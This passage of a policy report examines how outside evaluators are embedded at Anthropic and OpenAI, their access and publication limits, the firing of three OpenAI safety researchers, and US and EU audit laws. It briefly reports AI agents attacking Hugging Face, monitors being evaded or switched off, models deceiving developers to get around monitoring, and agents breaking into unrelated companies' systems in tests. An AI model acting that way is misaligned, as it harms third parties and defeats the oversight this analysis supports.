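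Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies worried that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would be harder for anyone to compare the two companies as METR did in May.

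Anthropic and METR found a less drastic solution. The embedded team doesn't share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but presumably also makes it harder for the team to ask a METR specialist about a strange result.

Redactions are hard to agree on because a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage in 2025, it needed to know how much more computing power the company had used for its newer models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers this kind of information commercially sensitive. Under the new terms, Anthropic could probably remove such a figure from a report, but METR could tell readers whether it thought the redaction was justified.

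METR had weaker rights a few months earlier. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR and Redwood Research then ran a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, but they could not independently reveal the company's redactions, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

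Even with a strong right to publish, evaluators can still have reasons to be cautious about what they write. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Any evaluator will have the same worry as long as developers can choose not to invite it back.

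### Limits on what OpenAI's evaluators can report

Apollo's agreement allows it to publish information from employee interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds records of this, it can publish the finding. If it finds none, and OpenAI refuses to confirm what she said, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions. The rule stops Apollo from presenting an employee's mistake as fact. But interviews are especially useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, and the rule lets OpenAI keep those out of the report.

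thezvi points out a stricter limit on Transluce, which can't share results about internal-only models with the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so this limit could keep the public from seeing findings about the kind of model that did the most damage.

Anthropic also restricts most of its evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Only METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.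 Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards.

According to Clubic, Anthropic starts new evaluators in a tier with fewer rights so it can check their skills and whether they can keep secrets. This precaution is sensible, but evaluators must then work under Anthropic's control before they can criticise the company freely, and Anthropic decides when that period ends. If Anthropic published its criteria and a time limit for promotion, it would be harder for the company to keep a critical evaluator in the first tier indefinitely.

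### Does Accenture meet the minimum conditions?

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published the open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. It had more than 200 signatories by mid-October. Besides its conditions on ownership, other business and pay, the letter calls for broad access, independent control of the findings and protection from retaliation.

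Accenture meets the condition on ownership, because no AI developer owns it, and there is no sign that its pay depends on what Faculty finds. But it fails the condition on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice that would help large companies use Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude.

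A damaging report by Faculty could therefore cost Accenture money, because Anthropic might not renew the evaluation contract and Accenture's clients might hesitate to buy systems built on Claude. Faculty's staff may be careful and honest, but their employer profits when customers trust the model they are testing. However, Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could. Its reputation with those clients would also suffer if it hid a serious fault.

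Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but urgency doesn't explain why it chose a business partner. Anthropic may have had few alternatives, since a large consultancy can supply staff much faster than METR can. But in October, Anthropic said that evaluators of its most advanced models must have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It defined independence as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Faculty meets that requirement when Anthropic is paying Accenture and Accenture also sells Claude.

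Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports, so "independence and transparency are critical". Accenture could show that it takes this seriously by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the consultants who sell Claude and publishing the contract's terms on payment and approval. The company would still fail the letter's condition on other business, but readers would know more about how much the conflict of interest could affect the results.

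Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has a strong interest in how developers control their agents because it was the victim of the July attack. But NVIDIA, which is buying the company, sells chips to AI developers, so Hugging Face could have the same problem as Accenture.

METR is in a better position, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It is also the only one of these organisations embedded at both companies, so if it overlooks a kind of problem, readers of its reports on both may never find out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight.

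### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of the promise

Altman's phrase "employee-like access" was vague, because few employees at a large company can see everything. METR suggested a clearer standard in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

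OpenAI's assessors get much less than this. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group of independent researchers, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots", she says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR report.

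Apollo's researchers can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager is ignoring a danger would find it hard to tell Apollo in private. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, trade secrets or technical difficulties, and it often approves the members of assessors' teams. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but OpenAI could also use it to exclude a known critic.

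METR can choose its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI agreed to show it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. If a model learned misaligned behavior in a different run, METR would not see the evidence.

thezvi makes perhaps the most important objection, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who studied only the models would have missed the decision by OpenAI's staff in June to let a hacking test continue after a security alert, while one who could read the staff's discussions might have questioned it.

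Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. This may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less reason to trust them than an independent assessment would. Goodfire is at least not desperate for OpenAI's money, since it reportedly turned down an acquisition offer that valued it at more than $5 billion.

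OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to the models and tools that matter most for checking important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask OpenAI for official statements about things they have learned informally.

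OpenAI's approach has some merit. A team with a specific question may learn more in four months than one that browses a company's files without one, and Apollo's four claims are precise enough for evidence to contradict them. OpenAI also chose credible organisations. Critics tend to compare OpenAI's terms with METR's at Anthropic, which are the best Anthropic offers anyone.

But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI promised more than it delivered. By 16 November it could have borrowed from the open letter, METR's proposals or Anthropic's agreement with METR. ITPro notes that OpenAI's announcement presented the assessments as part of its commitments under a White House accord, and thezvi says it did not mention Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly.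 thezvi hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman pledged.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the week before they published a letter to the company's oversight bodies on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

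Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned her former colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

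OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the violations, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

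Both accounts could be partly true. One of the researchers might have given an evaluator safety-relevant information that company policy protected. OpenAI may have strong evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same information. Nobody outside the company can tell, and each side has an obvious interest in having its version believed.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, but on narrower terms than METR had proposed. Balesni says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

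Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees need to know in advance what they can tell an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's rule is fairly easy to follow, because staff can treat METR's team as colleagues except on a few protected subjects. OpenAI's approved list gives some protection to the people on it, who can show that the company wanted them to talk, but everyone else has good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing a list of what staff can share and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

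### What embedded teams have found so far

METR had worked inside both companies before these agreements began. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a March 2026 METR report. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses from the summer pilot that affected the safeguards it was using.

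These results are encouraging because, within three weeks, one or two outsiders found faults in systems that each company's own staff had built. But it is usually clear whether an attack on a monitor has succeeded, while Apollo has the harder task of judging whether a model would work against its developers if it had the chance.

Since the October announcement, METR has published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and the other on AI systems that automate research. METR's list of publications does not show whether the embedded team wrote them. The first appeared five days after the announcement, so METR probably did much of that work under earlier arrangements.

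None of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have published findings by late November. Transluce's six weeks could end around the new year, but Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March 2027.

The terms do not seem to have changed since OpenAI announced them, though the company plans to extend some of the work. In its second assessment, Transluce would receive information about how test results influence decisions to release models. That would begin to address the complaint that nobody is checking OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to a broader test of monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

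### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot risks before they harm the public.

One difference from bank supervision is the number of people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. AI can help with the reading, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that it isn't a reliable substitute for people.

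Some evidence suggests that closer supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got more attention did not grow more slowly or earn less, but their loans were less risky and their results were steadier. However, the study measured the effect of attention, not of having examiners work inside a bank.

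Supervisors can also grow too close to a bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Regulators rotate examiners partly to prevent this. A small organisation like METR would find it hard to replace its team at Anthropic every few years. Apollo's four months at OpenAI give its researchers less time to grow close to the company, but also less time to learn how it works.

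Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that a bank will fix it, either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

Those supervisors had powers that no embedded AI evaluator has. US law gives bank examiners access to a bank's records, and the bank can't choose its examiners, set an end date for their work or let them talk only to approved employees. If the examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to correct it, impose a fine, restrict the bank's growth or remove its managers. METR and Apollo depend on contracts for their access, and they can't make a developer delay a release or retrain a model.

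AI evaluators can publish their findings, but bank examiners can't. US law keeps examiners' reports confidential, so the public may not learn about a bank's problems until the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. However, METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to rely on customers, politicians and the public to respond to what it publishes about the company. Redactions are therefore a bigger problem for METR than for a bank examiner, who can act on secret evidence.

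## What do laws and voluntary accords require?

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in. A law could give outside testers a right to enter, but few laws do. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law with such a requirement.

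The European Union's code already calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. California has set rules for testers but doesn't require anyone to hire them, and New York relies on disclosure. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Congress has a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the terms as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is tested | By whom | Independence | Access | Publication | Start |
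|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most capable models | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | External; criteria cover skill, security and confidentiality | Adequate access, information and time | Reports go to the regulator; the public may get a summary | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Public body or independent experts | Can include source code | No set duty to publish results | August 2026 |
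| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with very large models and revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on results | All materials reasonably necessary | Redacted report within 30 days | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to be | Organisations the state designates | No operational or management dependence; market-rate pay allowed | No guarantee | Testers report yearly on their methods | Criteria due by January 2028 |
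| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | Registered auditors | No relationship likely to impair objectivity | By contract | Report goes to the audited company | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to be | No outside tester required | Not applicable | Not applicable | Developers disclose their own work | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An external auditor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Signed September 2026 |
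| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large and very large developers | Auditors and licensed verification organisations | Government licence for verifiers | Unclear | Developers publish risk plans and reports on new models | Not law |

### Europe's two exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The requirement to bring in outsiders is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, not in the Act itself. Companies can sign the Code to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

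A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's assessment. It can also skip the evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, because there are too few good evaluators to repeat a full test for every minor update. But the developer compares the two models itself, and a company that offered poor pay or too little time might attract no qualified applicants. The developer must still justify the lack of an outside evaluator to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, which could challenge a weak excuse.

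The Code suggests 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations, but SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra. Under the Code, developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test questions without permission, which protects private tests like SecureBio's. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary of the developer's own report, and only if publishing it would help people assess or reduce the risk.

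Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and evaluate models itself. It can evaluate a model if the company's answers don't settle whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

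### Illinois will audit developers' promises

SB 315 had support from both parties. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models that only its own staff use. Every year it must hire a third party to check whether it has followed the framework and the bill's other disclosure rules.

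The audit covers the company's compliance, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every hacking test. An auditor who found that the monitors had been off, as OpenAI's were during the attack on Hugging Face, would have to report this if it was a material deviation. If the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor would have a much weaker basis for reporting a deviation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which might expose the lapse in monitoring, but developers still have a reason to keep their promises vague.

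The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on its findings. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's business of helping companies use Claude would bar it from auditing Anthropic. The developer also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and can hire the same one every year.

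Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. These restrictions may be reasonable for trade secrets, but they will make it harder for an auditor to compare documents or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

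The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish the report and a summary. The developer can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions, so even the officials who enforce the law may not see all the evidence.

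Some duties under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, such as protecting whistleblowers, begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first audit reports may therefore not appear until 2029. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build enough expertise.

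Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify, because it injured nobody and the law's definition of a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

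### California's rules for testers

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO's designation.

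An IVO can charge market rates to the company it assesses but can't accept pay that depends on the result. It must not rely on the company operationally or let the company control its conclusions. SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access. IVOs must send the state yearly reports on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings.

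CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the original bill, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence and doesn't decide the case. The change weakens developers' incentive to hire an IVO voluntarily, but it was probably right, because a presumption of care would have made a lenient certificate very valuable before anyone knew whether IVOs were any good.

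AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell or conduct the AI audits it covers, and the public will be able to report misconduct to the registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also can't take on an audit if they have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This includes a business partnership like Accenture's more clearly than Illinois's wording does. An earlier version would have banned auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the official summary of the final law doesn't mention this ban.

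### Disclosure in New York, a promise in Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws that require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Advocates wanted RAISE and California's earlier safety law, SB 53, to require outside audits, but neither does. The public can compare a developer's statements over time but has to trust the developer to tell the truth.

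Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Because there is no regulator to object, each signatory can largely decide for itself what counts as compliance. OpenAI, for example, counted its embedded assessments towards the accord.

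### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office, the bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but places its strictest duties on the companies that have spent the most on developing AI over the previous 36 months.

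The bill would require large developers to have yearly independent audits, according to what appears to be a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Very large developers would also need assessments by IVOs, which would check whether their safety plans adequately reduce catastrophic risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and the assessments would take place every six months. An IVO could therefore judge whether a plan was good enough, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its plan.

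Supporters and critics both worry that the bill would act too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safety plans early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight also needs records made as events happen. An auditor who arrives six months after a disputed release will learn little if nobody recorded who approved it and why.

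The bill has made little progress. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

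It would also affect state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Illinois already allows a milder version of this. Its law lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules if those rules require audits at least as strict as the state's. If Congress overrode the state laws and later weakened the federal audits, the United States could end up with less outside testing than Illinois has already required.

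### Why have a market for verification?

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, says it developed the idea of IVOs. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for legislators to write detailed rules. He says they should instead set a goal, such as adequately reducing catastrophic risks, and license competing organisations to work out how to check it. These verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and the government could withdraw the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by one of Freedman's colleagues, adds that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

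Some legislators like the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs), perhaps because it requires neither a large new agency nor blind trust in the companies. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying whether they would be useful. In a Fathom survey, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the concept, although few had probably heard of it before.

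Letting developers choose their own verifiers weakens the argument from competition, because the verifiers may compete to be lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. Fathom says a bad verifier would lose its licence, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. If its clients together had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of none in ten years. To find careless verifiers sooner, the government would have to repeat some of their tests or pay someone else to.

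### The warning about capture

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but warn that industry could capture them, meaning that organisations set up to check developers would come to serve them instead. They argue this can happen even if no developer owns or bribes a verifier, because developers control most of the information it needs. Verification could then "appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". They see early signs of this in how independent evaluators are increasingly described as embedded assessors.

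Kalkar and colleagues criticise the focus on catastrophes, which they believe lets developers set the agenda. Most of the US laws and bills on verification cover models, not the products businesses build on them. A verifier could approve the model behind a retailer's customer-service agent without checking whether the agent leaks customers' addresses. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to test particular uses of AI and to apply their findings only to the version and setting tested.

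Businesses that use AI often can't supply the evidence for such tests. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system and couldn't give state auditors credible and complete records in time. A law that required the retailer to have its agent checked would therefore also have to make the model's developer cooperate.

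The main proposed remedy is to have someone other than the developer settle disputes over access. The verifier would write down what it needed before testing began, and a public or independent body would check that the request was proportionate. If the developer objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. A verifier that still lacked evidence could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a developer would gain little by withholding information. SB 813 includes none of these measures. It also requires engineers from competing AI companies to sit on the working groups that help write its standards. Their expertise will be useful, but the law doesn't limit how many seats they can hold.

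Kalkar and colleagues are right about the gap, though some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI in everyday use and would gain clients if the law covered it. But skilled evaluators are already scarce, and requiring verification of thousands of ordinary products would probably produce many superficial reports. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses don't need an IVO. For example, a company might need one for a system that screens job applicants, but not for the same model when it drafts emails.

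### Which tests should governments run?

Governments could do more of the testing themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in other industries to decide how to divide the work for AI between public and private bodies. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and a mistake could do great harm. Private auditors could check companies' management and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers, under public supervision.

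METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that private testers can handle deep access too. A better reason to use a government tester is that few private evaluators can judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate, because the correct answers are secret. Governments can also compel a company to cooperate, as the European Commission now can. Governments should therefore run the tests that depend on secret knowledge or legal force, while private evaluators could do most of the rest.

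The common objection is that governments don't have the staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for this work, far more than METR employs. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want society to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Governments will struggle to match developers' salaries, but UK AISI's record in testing OpenAI's safeguards shows that a public body can attract skilled people.

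Politics is harder to deal with. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in UK AISI's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July the Trump administration, in its AI plan, told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. A tester can follow either instruction honestly, but in both cases the government chose which faults it would look for. A government may also be in a dispute with the company it tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a standoff that ended when the Trump administration lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models. After such a dispute, a company might reasonably fear how officials would use a bad test result, and the public might doubt a good result for a company the president favoured.

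A government could instead supervise private testers through a body that politicians can't easily direct. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" like the one the United States created after Enron's collapse. Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. Such a regulator could pay good salaries and have some independence from the White House, but it would depend on the companies it regulates. By contrast, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a framework for testing frontier models before their release.

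### Protection for uninvited researchers

These laws and accords do little to protect people who test a model without an invitation. A researcher who tries to get past ChatGPT's safeguards may break OpenAI's terms of service and lose their account. Researchers also worry about being sued under US laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing faults, and not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter in support. Because a researcher's messages can look just like an attacker's, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance. It also proposed that developers explain any suspension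 and hear appeals.

Progress in the law has been slow. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on generative AI from the copy-protection law. It concluded that researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and the policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover someone who studies whether a model gives deceptive answers.

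The EU Code comes closest to the 2024 proposal. Signatories promise to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against them legally or by closing their accounts. In return, the evaluators must not misuse people's data, disrupt the service or endanger the public. Developers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. But developers choose which evaluators get this access, so the promise doesn't protect researchers who never applied or were turned down.

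American legislators have mostly focused on protecting people with an official role. Illinois's whistleblower rules cover developers' employees. An early draft of the federal legislation would have shielded licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. SB 813 offers no protection to uninvited researchers. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt narrow protections for researchers who follow good practice, while still holding people responsible for real harm.

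A developer can give up only its own right to sue, so its promises can't fully protect researchers. If a researcher attacked the retailer's customer-service agent and it revealed a real customer's address, the retailer and the customer could both sue, even if the model's developer had promised not to. A law could protect the researcher from the retailer too, provided the researcher used test accounts and reported the fault promptly. It should not protect someone whose AI agent broke into an unrelated company's systems, as models did in Irregular's tests.
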